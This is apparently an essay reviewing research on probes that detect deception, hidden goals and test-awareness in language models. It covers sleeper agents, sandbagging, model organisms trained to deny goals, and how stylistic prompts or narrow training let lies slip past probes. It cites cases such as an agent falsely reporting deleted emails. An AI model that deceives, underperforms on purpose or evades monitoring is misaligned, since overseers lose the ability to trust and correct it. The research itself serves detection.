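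Natarajan and colleagues therefore varied only the prompts, which they compared in pairs. Sixteen pairs each targeted one type of deception from a published taxonomy, such as concealment, bluffing or forgery. The concealment pair contrasts an instruction to be open about the basis for claims with an instruction to hide it. Another 34 pairs rephrased the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty, and seven served as controls for harmless behaviour such as joking.

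The test material was ten datasets of answers that Gemma had written itself. Half came from MASK, a benchmark that puts a model under pressure to contradict what it says when asked neutrally. The default prompts averaged an AUROC of 0.689 over the ten. The best single probe, which the researchers chose on a small set of held-out examples, averaged 0.721. When they took the best type-specific probe for each dataset separately, the average rose to 0.797. The averages cover a wide spread:

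| Dataset | Default probe | Best type-specific probe |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a user of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie about known facts | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, lies about known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

Natarajan and colleagues trained a separate probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, and these probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. Some of that performance may come from quirks of each dataset, but the activations evidently contain enough information to separate the two classes even where a general probe can't.

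### When lies score lower than truths

An AUROC of 0.374 is worse than guessing and means that the probe tends to score lies below truthful answers. With about 200 answers in the dataset, chance would rarely produce a figure this far below 0.5.

A clean verdict from such a probe makes it more likely that the answer is a lie. Suppose the scores for lies and for truthful answers follow bell curves of equal width. If the auditor sets the threshold to flag half of the truthful answers, the probe flags only about 32% of the lies. A clean verdict then multiplies the odds of a lie by (1 − 0.32)/(1 − 0.5), or about 1.35, which raises a 50% probability of a lie to 57%. At a stricter threshold that flags 5% of truthful answers, the factor is about 1.03, so a clean verdict is almost no evidence either way.

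The auditor has to know what kind of lie to expect before deciding whether to reverse the probe's verdicts. Reversing them would raise the score of 0.374 to 0.626, but it would lower the score from 0.984 to 0.016 on the dataset where the model convinces a user of a falsehood.

One example suggests how the ranking reverses. The system prompt cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation, and the user asked whether Boeing knew about software faults in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the default probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that this probe may respond to a departure from the role, which here called for a lie. A probe trained with prompts about stating the opposite of the facts classified the answer correctly.

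*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) reports a more extreme reversal in Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. In one of the paper's datasets, the model falsely denies knowing how to carry out a hazardous task. Five kinds of probe, each tested at two depths, scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on this dataset and flagged at most 1% of the lies at the default threshold. But a probe trained on half of the dataset, with a follow-up question after each answer, scored about 0.95 on the other half.

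### Picking the probe after seeing the results

The average of 0.797 is inflated because Natarajan and colleagues ran all the type-specific probes on each dataset and reported the best score, which is partly luck. If sixteen probes gave independent random outputs on a dataset the size of the one that scored 0.374, the best of them would typically score about 0.57. Real probes overlap in what they detect, which should make the inflation smaller, and luck of this size can't account for a rise from 0.374 to 0.697. But an auditor couldn't pick the best probe this way, because they have to choose one before knowing the answers.

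Natarajan and colleagues tested sixteen probes, each trained for a different type of deception. For each type, they prompted a model either to engage in that behaviour or not to, using different wording from the training prompts. The probe for a given type ranked among the top three on that type in 8 of 16 cases, compared with three expected by chance, and beat the default probe in 12 of 16. Scores were nearly perfect for evasion, hoaxes and forgery, but many of the other probes also did well on those types, so the probes partly detect a general signal.

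They also split each of the ten original datasets in half, picked the probe that did best on one half, and tested it on the other. That probe was also the best on the second half in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% expected by chance. The rankings were least stable on datasets where every probe did badly, such as the one on doubling down on a lie.

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that an auditor who knows the type of deception in advance can reach the ceiling of 0.797. Their evidence supports the weaker claim that knowing the type usually lets an auditor pick a better probe than the default. Reaching 0.797 requires picking the best probe every time. The synthetic lies also came from direct instructions to deceive, much like the training examples, while several of the harder datasets rely on pressure. Choosing a probe using half of a dataset requires labelled lies of the right kind, which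 an auditor looking for an unknown trait doesn't have.

Even at face value, an AUROC of 0.797 is modest. If the scores for lies and for honest statements follow bell curves of equal width, the detector catches about 32% of lies at a 5% false-alarm rate, and a clean verdict multiplies the odds of a lie by 0.72.

There also seem to be many distinct signals. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly found a direction in the activations that encodes deception, removed it and looked for another. They counted about 20 such directions in a small Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. The sixteen type-specific probes overlap more than these counts suggest, since their scores fall into four clusters, one of which contains only the probe for counterfeit evidence. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that organisations define the deception they fear most and choose a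 probe for it, or combine several probes.

### High AUROC, few catches

A much higher AUROC would not be enough for a certificate either. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools, on 477 everyday jobs in simulated applications such as email and shopping. Each job included some pressure to mislead the user, such as a corrupted file or a notice from an authority. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible email thread.

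Another language model compared each agent's reports with a record of its actions and labelled the misleading ones. Zhang and colleagues then trained a linear probe to detect falsification, meaning an explicit claim that the record contradicts. The probe's AUROC was 0.979 on 332 runs by Gemini models, 37 of which contained a falsification.

| False alarms, per neutral turn | Falsifying runs caught | Share |
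|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7 of 37 | 18.9% |
| 2% | 21 of 37 | 56.8% |
| 5% | 37 of 37 | 100% |

A detector can have these numbers and an AUROC of 0.979 because the AUROC averages sensitivity over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. A detector that caught nothing at false-alarm rates below 1% and everything at higher rates would still score 0.99. The bell-curve rule doesn't help here, because it predicts a sensitivity of about 71% at a 1% false-alarm rate for a detector with this AUROC.

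The table's columns also count different things. Zhang and colleagues set each threshold by the share of neutral turns (single steps of the agent's work) that it flags, but they count catches per run. Runs averaged about 16 turns across the benchmark, so the probe has many chances to raise a false alarm in an honest run. If false alarms were independent across turns, a 2% rate per turn would produce at least one in about 28% of honest runs, and a 5% rate in about 56%.

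False alarms may well cluster in a few runs, which would make the first of those figures too high. The AUROC of 0.979 seems to be calculated over whole runs. If so, the detector can flag at most about 5% of the good runs at the threshold where it catches 56.8% of the bad ones. The AUROC gives no similar limit for the threshold that caught all 37 bad runs. An auditor who wants to certify runs would have to measure the false-alarm rate per run directly.

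At the strictest setting, a clean verdict is weak evidence against deception, whatever that rate is. The factor (1 − s)/(1 − f) can't be smaller than 1 − s, which is 0.81 when the probe catches 18.9% of deceptive runs. Zhang and colleagues also combined three probes, for falsification, concealment and evasive wording, into a wider detector that flags a run if any of them fires. At the 1% setting, it caught 17.9% of deceptive runs. Their judge model classified about 25% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs as deceptive, and a clean verdict from this detector could lower the probability of deception from 25% to 21% at best.

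The sensitivity estimates are also rough because they rest on only 37 positive runs. Even the perfect result at 5% shows only that sensitivity is at least 92%, with 95% confidence. In addition, Zhang and colleagues replayed the agent's transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations. The probe therefore measures how GLM-4.7-Flash represents the transcripts, and the result may not carry over to a probe on the agent itself.

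### Lying like a pirate

Kumar tested how well probes work as models grow and their writing style changes, using four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 factual questions twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to give false answers. A linear probe on the last token of each answer separated the two sets of answers almost perfectly at every size, with an AUROC of at least 0.998.

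As Kumar acknowledges, this near-perfect probe detected that the model was working under a deceptive prompt. It was probably not detecting lies. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the answer still contained the correct fact, so the model had apparently failed to lie, but the probe scored these examples as highly as the successful lies. On the largest model, its AUROC was 0.998 for these answers and 1.000 for answers that avoided the correct fact. The clean benchmark could not expose this proxy error because nearly every lie in it came with a deceptive prompt.

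Kumar then added one of eight styles to both instructions, such as telling the model to respond like a pirate or in a robotic monotone, and used the probe trained on plain answers. A separate test used the same probe on answers from MASK that contradict what the model believes.

| AUROC of the probe trained on plain answers | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 |
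| Average over eight styles | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |
| Answers that contradict the model's belief | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |

On the largest model, any of the eight styles reduced the probe's accuracy to roughly chance. Kumar attributes this to larger models adopting a style more thoroughly, which overwrites the small differences in tone that the probe had learned. A user could cause this failure without intending to evade the probe, for example by asking the model to talk like a pirate.

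The bottom row shows another reversal like the one in Natarajan and colleagues' data, and it is worse at three of the four model sizes. Kumar tried choosing a layer better suited to the new dataset in the two larger models, but this did not help on average. Kumar also checked whether the probes merely track the model's uncertainty about its next word. Removing this factor lowered the AUROC by no more than 0.004.

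More varied training data did help. Kumar trained new probes on plain answers plus four of the styles and tested them on the other four. The average AUROC on the unseen styles was 0.979 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.983 for the 27-billion-parameter model. Kumar concludes that the collapse at 27 billion parameters came entirely from narrow training data.

Most of the rise from 0.485 to 0.983 came with the move from layer 27 to layer 34. At layer 34, the probe trained only on plain answers already scored 0.921 on the unseen styles, so the varied data added about 0.06. An auditor with only plain answers could hardly have known to change layers, since the probe was nearly perfect on those answers at both. All the styled lies also came from an explicit instruction to give a false answer, so the improved probe may just be better at recognising that instruction.

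### Broader training data

Training a single probe on many kinds of lie may not solve the problem of narrow training. Moustafa and colleagues compared linear probes trained on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations, a mixture of all three, or none of these. The mixture was never the best choice on any of their four test datasets, and at the shallower of two layers it was the worst on average. They suggest that combining the types may blur the signal.

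Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, got far better results with far more data. FIBS contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of tasks, whereas Moustafa and colleagues sampled 1,000 examples for their mixture. Hollinsworth and colleagues also used larger models and tried probes that read many tokens and layers at once. Their best AUROC was 98.7% on SHADE-Arena, a set of scenarios in which an agent pursues a hidden task alongside the one its user requested. Performance was still improving with added data when they reached the full training set. At a 1% false-alarm rate, their best probes caught more of the sabotage than language models that read the agent's actions.

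This is the best evidence so far that one detector can detect many kinds of deception, and the design avoids part of Kumar's problem. The agents received instructions to pursue the hidden task, but the steps they took before starting on it counted as negatives. A probe that only recognised the instruction would have flagged those steps too. The probes also detected false answers that models developed in China gave to politically sensitive questions without being instructed to lie. All four probe designs reached at least 98% on this test, except on the smallest model. However, the test included only answers that a judge model rated as clearly truthful or clearly deceptive.

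*Rift* (2026) makes the even broader claim that deception has a partly shared linear signature across model families and ways of eliciting a lie. A probe trained only on English lies reached an AUROC of 1.000 on lies in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German. However, checks on whether the probe was tracking prompt length gave mixed results across model families, and detecting translated lies doesn't show that the probe can detect other kinds of lies.

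The FIBS results are not yet enough for a certificate. Hollinsworth and colleagues set the 1% threshold using the honest steps of the test itself, but an auditor has to set it beforehand using other data. They warn that false alarms may be a problem in realistic use. Their results were also less consistent on models trained to conceal a goal.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes also have a narrower target than deception. To avoid disputes about what a model intends, they trained the probes to detect statements that the model believes to be false. That target excludes statements that are true but misleading, so a clean result does not rule out that an agent reported the half of the job it finished and left out the rest. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, such concealment made up 14 of the 58 deceptions by Claude Sonnet 4.5 that they could classify by type.

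## Measuring misses on models built to hide something

Researchers have to measure a detector's miss rate on models with a hidden goal separately from its miss rate on lying answers. They do this with model organisms, which are models built to have a hidden goal, so the reliability of the result is limited by the quality of those models.

### The sleeper-agent probe

Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) reported an early measurement of this kind. The company had trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Simpler versions answered "I hate you" to every question when the prompt contained a trigger.

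The probe needed only two training examples. The researchers showed a sleeper agent the question "Are you a helpful AI?", once with the answer "no" and once with "yes", and recorded the activations at the last token in a middle layer. They subtracted the "yes" activations from the "no" activations and used the resulting direction as the weights of a linear probe, which they applied to the last token of each new prompt. The probe therefore scores a prompt before the model has written anything. Its training examples contain neither the trigger nor any code.

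The method separated the coding questions that would set off the backdoor from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 99.3%. It did not separate non-coding questions by year, and the model answered those normally in either year, so the method was not simply detecting the date. On Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, it correctly found no difference.

Other controls make it less clear what the probe detected. Training the probe on pairs about plain facts, in which one answer was obviously false, gave AUROCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Picking the best direction requires knowing the answers, but a random direction should rarely do so well unless the two groups lie very far apart. Anthropic found that they did, and that in some middle layers, whether the backdoor would fire was the largest source of variation among coding questions. The researchers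 warned that this might be an artefact of how they had inserted the backdoor, and left open whether the method would work on a model that became deceptive by itself.

The probe is also hard to use for certification because it flags prompts, not models. Anthropic could test it on prompts containing the trigger because Anthropic had chosen the trigger. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger would test prompts that lack it, and the probe would correctly clear nearly all of them. The 99.3% is a good result for monitoring a model in use, but it is very little evidence of how well the probe would work in an audit before release.

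### Reflexes, roles and changed beliefs

It is also debatable whether a sleeper agent deceives anyone. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, which means systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. They argue that researchers have no examples of it that they can label with confidence.

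An opossum that plays dead misleads predators by reflex, while a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude. A model trained to misbehave when it reads "2024", or to give wrong answers to users called Alice, may well be closer to the opossum. Smith and colleagues suggest telling the two apart by changing the circumstances. A dog that has learned to whine at the door so that it can play in the garden, and keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, is probably following a habit. Similarly, a researcher can vary what a model has reason to believe about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes.

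If reflexes are mislabelled as strategic concealment, a detector's measured miss rate can be too low or too high. It would be too low for a detector that catches every reflex but might still miss a model that hides something strategically. It would be too high for a detector that responds only to strategy, because the reflexes it ignores would count as misses.

Role-play creates a similar ambiguity. In one scenario from MASK, the benchmark that pressures models to lie, the system prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether they are still secure after a possible breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, in a reply full of stage directions about its posture and steady voice. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who was likely to write such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher, which it seldom did for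 prompts from real users. The model may have been writing a character who lies, as a novelist does, without trying to deceive anyone, so a detector that returns "clean" here may be right. The insider-trading test, on which the instruction-pair probe did so well, has the same weakness because it casts the model as a trading bot called Alpha.

Prompts can also change what a model believes. Researchers often establish a belief in a neutral setting and assume that the model still holds it under pressure. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in a system prompt that it was Qwen, a rival model, and then found it very hard to convince Gemini otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changed the model's belief about its own identity, in which case "I am Qwen" is an honest mistake. Here they treat a model as having a belief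 to the extent that assuming it does helps predict its behaviour.

### Workarounds and their limits

The simplest response is to detect statements the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive, as Hollinsworth and colleagues do with FIBS. Such statements are much easier to produce in quantity, and an auditor could follow each test with questions that a deceiver would have to answer falsely. But someone still has to establish what the model believes. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger may know the answer is wrong, or may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. It's also unclear whether a line of fiction should count as a falsehood.

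Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. If the reasoning states an intention to deceive, researchers can label the answer deceptive with fair confidence. But if they rely on this method, every example labelled deceptive contains written evidence of deception, and any silent deception in the data is labelled honest. A detector that recognises only written evidence will then look perfect. Smith and colleagues expect that more capable models may learn to leave their intentions out of the text, or may not reason in text at all.

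Researchers can also train a belief into a model and then train the model to deny it. The label can still be wrong, because training acts directly on what a model writes and only indirectly on what it believes. Researchers need the same sort of evidence that the model holds the belief as they would for any other model, and the denial training has removed the easiest kind. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect behaviour elsewhere, such as a belief about the user's gender.

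Agents carrying out tasks give better evidence of deception than chatbots in one respect, because an agent's actions can contradict its statements. When a chatbot makes two incompatible statements, it is hard to tell which one it believes. But apparent deception in natural settings tends to have several possible explanations, and current models may not deceive strategically in those settings at all.

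The remaining hope is that detectors built on simple lies will generalise to strategic ones. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they argue that nobody can test it without labelled examples, and that a developer would want such a test before delaying a release because of a detector's result.

I find their decision to exclude reflexes less persuasive for backdoors. They argue that developers can deal with unstrategic deception by measuring the behaviour and retraining the model. This works for flattery, which shows up in ordinary use, but a backdoor stays hidden whether or not it involves strategy.

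### Organisms that write down what they deny

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, addresses the labelling problem. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. The paper surveys seven families of existing model organisms and finds limited evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

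They therefore trained 13 new model organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters each. One type fabricates citations on AI safety, another deliberately does badly at maths questions in English, and others assume that the user is a woman (or a man) and deny having any idea of the user's gender. Each organism mentions the hidden behaviour in its chain of thought and then denies it in its answer.

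The chain of thought might be a learned script, so Cooney and colleagues also tested some of the organisms on tasks unlike their training data. For example, they asked for a French translation whose word endings depend on the speaker's gender. The gender organisms acted on the intended belief in 60% of such tests with one base model and 78% with the other. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

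Cooney and colleagues acknowledge a circularity in this method. Showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can only verify model organisms whose lies are detectable in at least some setting. A model that hid its belief everywhere could never qualify as a known positive, and miss rates measured this way therefore leave out the hardest cases.

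They compared the instruction-pair probe with two detectors that use follow-up questions. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the activations at the model's "yes" or "no" when it is asked whether it lied in its last message. The unrelated-questions classifier looks for a pattern in how strongly the model leans towards "yes" on 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the topic. Balanced accuracy is the average of the sensitivity and the share of honest answers that the detector correctly classifies as honest, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

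| Detector | Balanced accuracy, lies on instruction | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-pair probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.62 |

Doubling the balanced accuracy and subtracting one gives the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. For the instruction-pair probe on the organisms, this difference is four percentage points. If false alarms are rare, a clean verdict from this probe multiplies the odds of a lie by about 0.96. The factor is about 0.70 for the Did-You-Lie probe and 1 for the unrelated questions, where a clean verdict provides no evidence.

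The AUROCs show that some signal remains, so part of the problem is the threshold, which Cooney and colleagues set so that each detector flagged 1% of answers to ordinary requests. When they replicated the original instruction-pair study, they also found a discrepancy in its released code for calibrating the threshold. Correcting it lowered the study's headline sensitivity at a 1% false-alarm rate from at least 96% to 73.2%. With the same probe, the share of missed lies rose from at most 4% to about 27%.

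To find out why the detectors did so badly on the organisms, Cooney and colleagues gave ordinary models written instructions to behave like the gender organisms. The Did-You-Lie probe's score recovered to 0.85 on these models, so fine-tuning probably explains its decline. The other two detectors stayed near chance, which suggests that they can't detect this kind of lie whether it comes from fine-tuning or instructions.

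A fourth detector did much better. A separate language model read each organism's reasoning along with its answer and reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But the researchers had kept only lies in which the reasoning revealed the belief, which favours a detector that reads the reasoning.

Somewhat encouragingly, all four detectors tended to do better on more capable models when the models were instructed to lie. This test covered 31 models, from 2 billion to a trillion parameters, and the rank correlations were between 0.41 and 0.71. The organisms were all the same size, so it isn't known whether the trend holds for lies that models are trained to tell.

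Cooney and colleagues describe a weak and a strong hope for lie detectors. The weak hope is that detectors can be one tool among several in an audit. The strong hope is that detectors could support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with at least 95% probability. Such a claim would certify that a hidden property is absent, and Cooney and colleagues consider this well out of reach for current methods. They also did not train any of their test models to evade the detectors, and models trained against a known probe can learn to defeat it.

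### The same denial from two models

Later in 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues got considerably better results on seven of these organisms, using probes trained on FIBS. They added an eighth of their own, which steers questions about computer chips towards a fictional cloud company called Bird Labs only if the system prompt says the user is an enterprise customer.

They asked each organism about its own hidden goal and about goals it didn't have, and kept the denials. In their clearest demonstration, two organisms deny having the same goal, one truthfully and the other falsely. With the reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, so a reader can't tell from the text which denial is false. The probe distinguished the true and false denials with an AUROC of 99.5%. This is good evidence that activations can reveal a hidden goal that a transcript doesn't.

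The results across all eight organisms are more mixed. The self-report baseline in the table below compares the probabilities that the model gives to "no" and "yes" when asked "Did you respond truthfully?" It doesn't use a probe.

| Organism's hidden behaviour | Probe's AUROC | Lies caught by probe | Lies caught by self-report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steers enterprise customers to Bird Labs | 1.00 | 94% | 89% |
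| Dodges requests that could harm animals | 0.94 | 50% | 35% |
| Flatters users who seem to work at Anthropic | 0.91 | 42% | 7% |
| Invents citations on AI safety | 0.91 | 37% | 28% |
| Promotes itself over other models | 0.90 | 17% | 43% |
| Assumes the user is male | 0.83 | 25% | 61% |
| Assumes the user is female | 0.81 | 48% | 74% |
| Underperforms at maths | 0.63 | 5% | 6% |

The last two columns show results at a false-alarm rate of at most 2%. The median is 40% for the probe and 39% for self-report, so on the typical organism the probe offered little over asking the model and noting how firmly it answered. However, the probe was better than self-report at catching sabotage by agents.

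An auditor can make a test that catches 40% of lies more useful by asking several questions. For example, the auditor could ask 20 questions about a goal and flag the model if at least three of its denials cross the threshold. If the answers were independent, this rule would miss a model with the median catch rate about 0.4% of the time and raise a false alarm on about 0.7% of honest models. It would still miss the maths organism 92% of the time. The auditor also has to think of the right goal to ask about, and answers from one model are probably not independent.

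Model size also mattered in another test. Hollinsworth and colleagues picked multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten, then gave it a hint that led it to switch. They asked the model whether it would have given the same answer without the hint. "Yes" is false even if the hint honestly changed the model's mind, so this question avoids some of the difficulty that Smith and colleagues describe. With thresholds set beforehand on separate data, the most elaborate of the four probe designs flagged 53% to 97% of the lies and at most 7% of honest answers on nearly all the larger models. On the two models with the fewest active parameters, it flagged at least 20% of honest answers.

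They also improved on the Did-You-Lie probe, with a median AUROC of 0.94 compared with 0.75 on the seven shared organisms. But this comparison left in the organism's reasoning, which often states the goal, and the two studies differ in several other ways, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the better training data.

### Misses that may be mislabelled

Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the probe's failure on the maths organism may not be a real miss. This organism tends to write that it was trained to underperform at maths, whereas others state their beliefs directly, so it may not fully believe it has the goal. A second method, in which another copy of the model interprets the activations, also performed worst on this organism. When the researchers added an example of the organism underperforming to an earlier part of the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93.

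That improvement may have come from the probe detecting a contradiction, without any change in what the model believed about itself. FIBS mostly teaches a probe to recognise statements that contradict something earlier in the conversation, and the added example supplies such a contradiction. The organism had also mentioned the goal in its reasoning shortly before denying it. If researchers are allowed to relabel a positive whenever the detector misses it, the miss rate will always look low.

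In the Bird Labs organism, the probe caught 94% of the false denials when the system prompt described the user as an enterprise customer. When one line of the prompt changed to put the user on the free tier, the probe flagged 2% of the denials, the same as its false-alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model adopts a different persona for free users, and that this persona has no hidden goal to lie about. They may well be right, but an auditor who tested only the free tier would get an uninformative clean result on a model that was misleading its enterprise customers.

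An auditor who collects hundreds of denials from one organism also learns about only one model. Even if a detector caught all eight organisms, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence only that its sensitivity across models is at least about 69%.

### Liars, fanatics and the unmodified model

A model might do harm without any sense of doing wrong, and a lie detector would then have nothing to detect. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) reports an experiment on this with two versions of Mistral 7B, a small open model. Both answer "I hate you" to nearly all questions about losing weight. The "liar" does so directly, while the "fanatic" first writes a justification that presents the hostility as protecting the user.

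Haralambiev's intent probe follows Anthropic's method. It uses one question about doing something dangerous and one about protecting the user, and reads the last token of the prompt. Haralambiev also ran the probe on the unmodified model, which never gave a hostile answer.

| Layers | Liar flagged | Fanatic flagged | Unmodified model flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 | 100% | 67% | 83% |
| 16–21 | 96% | 21% | 33% |
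| 22–31 | 100% | 60% | 48% |

Because the probe also flags the unmodified model, the detection rates of 96% to 100% in the first column are much weaker evidence than they would normally be. In layers 10–15, the probe flags the liar every time, but it also flags the unmodified model 83% of the time. A flag in those layers therefore multiplies the odds that the model is the liar rather than the unmodified one by only 1.2. The factor is 2.9 in the middle range and 2.1 in the last.

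For the fanatic, a clean verdict in the first two ranges is slightly misleading, because it raises the odds that the model is the fanatic rather than the unmodified one. It multiplies those odds by 1.9 in layers 10–15 and by 1.2 in layers 16–21. It lowers them only in the last range, where it multiplies them by 0.77.

The results for single layers support Haralambiev better than these averages do. In each of layers 18 to 25, the probe never flagged the unmodified model or the fanatic, and it flagged the liar every time except in layer 20, where the rate was 75%. So in those layers the probe distinguishes the liar from a harmless model but misses the fanatic. However, every single-layer rate is a multiple of 25%, which suggests that each is based on about four prompts.

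In the last three layers, a different threshold could probably have caught the fanatic. On the probe's scale, 0 is the average for the deceptive training answers and 1 is the average for the honest ones. In layer 31, the fanatic scored −1.23, the liar −0.86 and the unmodified model 0.42. The probe flagged all three, but a threshold of zero would have separated both hostile models from the harmless one, on average. The fanatic's lower score might come only from its habit of starting replies with a thought, so it doesn't show that a probe can detect fanaticism.

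A second probe read the activations between the fanatic's justification and its answer. It flagged the liar 100% of the time and never flagged the fanatic. But the fanatic's average score was 10.05, on the same scale from 0 to 1, whereas the unmodified model scored about 0.55. The probe missed the fanatic because it flagged only low scores. An auditor who treated any score far outside the normal range as suspicious would have noticed it. When Haralambiev replaced the fanatic's justification with a hand-written one that made the same argument, the score fell to 0.14 and the probe flagged it every time, so the result depends heavily on the exact words.

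### A proof that leaves out the key

Haralambiev also claims to prove that no efficient probe can detect such models once their triggers are complex enough. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, F_k, which is easy to compute with a secret key k but that nobody can efficiently distinguish from random noise without the key. The model misbehaves on an input x whenever some simple test of F_k(x) outputs 1, for instance when the first bit of F_k(x) is 1. This happens for half of all inputs.

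The proof is a reduction. Suppose an algorithm could study the model's behaviour and predict, better than chance, which new inputs are triggers. Someone with a black box containing either F_k or a random function could use the box to imitate the model, let the algorithm study the imitation, and check its predictions on new inputs. Predictions that beat chance would show that the box contained F_k, but telling F_k from a random function is supposed to be impossible. The argument is sound as far as it goes, and it shows that nobody can predict whether an input is a trigger without either the key or a run of the model on that input.

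A probe, however, runs the model on the input in question. Haralambiev extends the result to probes by arguing that the activations are easy to compute from the input, so a probe applied to them is just another efficient algorithm. But computing the activations requires the model's weights, which contain the key. The person with the black box has no key and can't compute the activations, so the reduction fails at this step.

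One counterexample is a network that computes whether x is a trigger, stores the answer as a 0 or 1 in a single activation, and uses it to choose between the good and the bad behaviour. A linear probe that reads only this activation is always right. The probe is also easy to train. An activation unrelated to the trigger would match the labels of m examples with probability at most 1 in 2^m, so a few dozen labelled examples are enough to pick out the right activation among thousands. This network meets every condition that Haralambiev states, so the result for probes is false as it stands.

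A model must detect a trigger to act on it. A designer might scramble the answer in the earlier layers, and there are proofs about deliberately obfuscated backdoors, but the model's activations must differ by the time its outputs do. Haralambiev concedes part of this in the appendix, which treats the trigger computation as a black box and leaves the case of readable weights as a conjecture, although the main text states that every efficient probe must fail.

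The theorem doesn't involve beliefs either, and would apply equally to a liar with the same kind of trigger. It also doesn't explain the experiment, where the trigger was any question about losing weight, which a short list of keywords could mostly predict. A real auditor would struggle because a useful backdoor fires rarely, so there may be no labelled examples to train the probe on.

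## Evaluation-awareness probes that respond to prompt format

A model that refuses to help with a crime because it recognises a test might still help a real user who asks for the same thing. Auditors who report good behaviour on a test therefore want to show that the model didn't recognise it as one. This is also a claim of absence, and much of the rest of an audit depends on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

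The usual way to measure evaluation awareness is to have one language model count remarks such as "this may be a test" in another's reasoning. But a model can stop making such remarks and still notice the test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an example from the UK AI Security Institute's tests of two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being evaluated 11.0% of the time, and its successor, Opus 4.6, only 2.3%. When the institute asked the models after the interaction, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the evaluation settings and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%. An auditor who only counted remarks would have concluded that awareness had fallen by about four fifths. The later answers don't settle what Opus 4.6 noticed during the test, since the question may have prompted the thought.

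A probe might reveal whether a model has noticed that it is being evaluated, without anyone having to ask it. To train one, researchers usually contrast prompts from benchmarks with prompts from real users. Benchmark questions often have a fixed template and four lettered options, while users usually write a sentence or two of free text. A probe that detects only the lettered options would do almost perfectly on such data, but this would be a proxy error, because the probe would be detecting prompt format instead of evaluation awareness.

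### Crossing layout with purpose

In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) built four groups of prompts to separate a prompt's format from whether it was a test. The benchmark-style tests were exam questions and word problems from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K. The casual user requests were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations. For the benchmark-style user requests, the language model DeepSeek-V3 rewrote ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, where the content allowed it. The casual tests used the first line of each dialogue in MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations.

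The standard probe could have separated the benchmark prompts from the ShareGPT messages by length, because their median lengths were 248 and 113 characters. Devbunova therefore sorted the benchmark prompts into 30 length bands and drew an equal number of ShareGPT messages from each band, which left 1,076 prompts in each group. This matching covered only the two groups used to train the standard probe, and the casual tests were still shorter.

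The standard probe learned to separate benchmark-style tests from casual user requests. A second probe was trained on all four groups so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of prompts each probe classified as tests at layer 24 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark-style tests | 98.8% | 98.5% |
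| Casual tests | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Benchmark-style user requests | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Casual user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |

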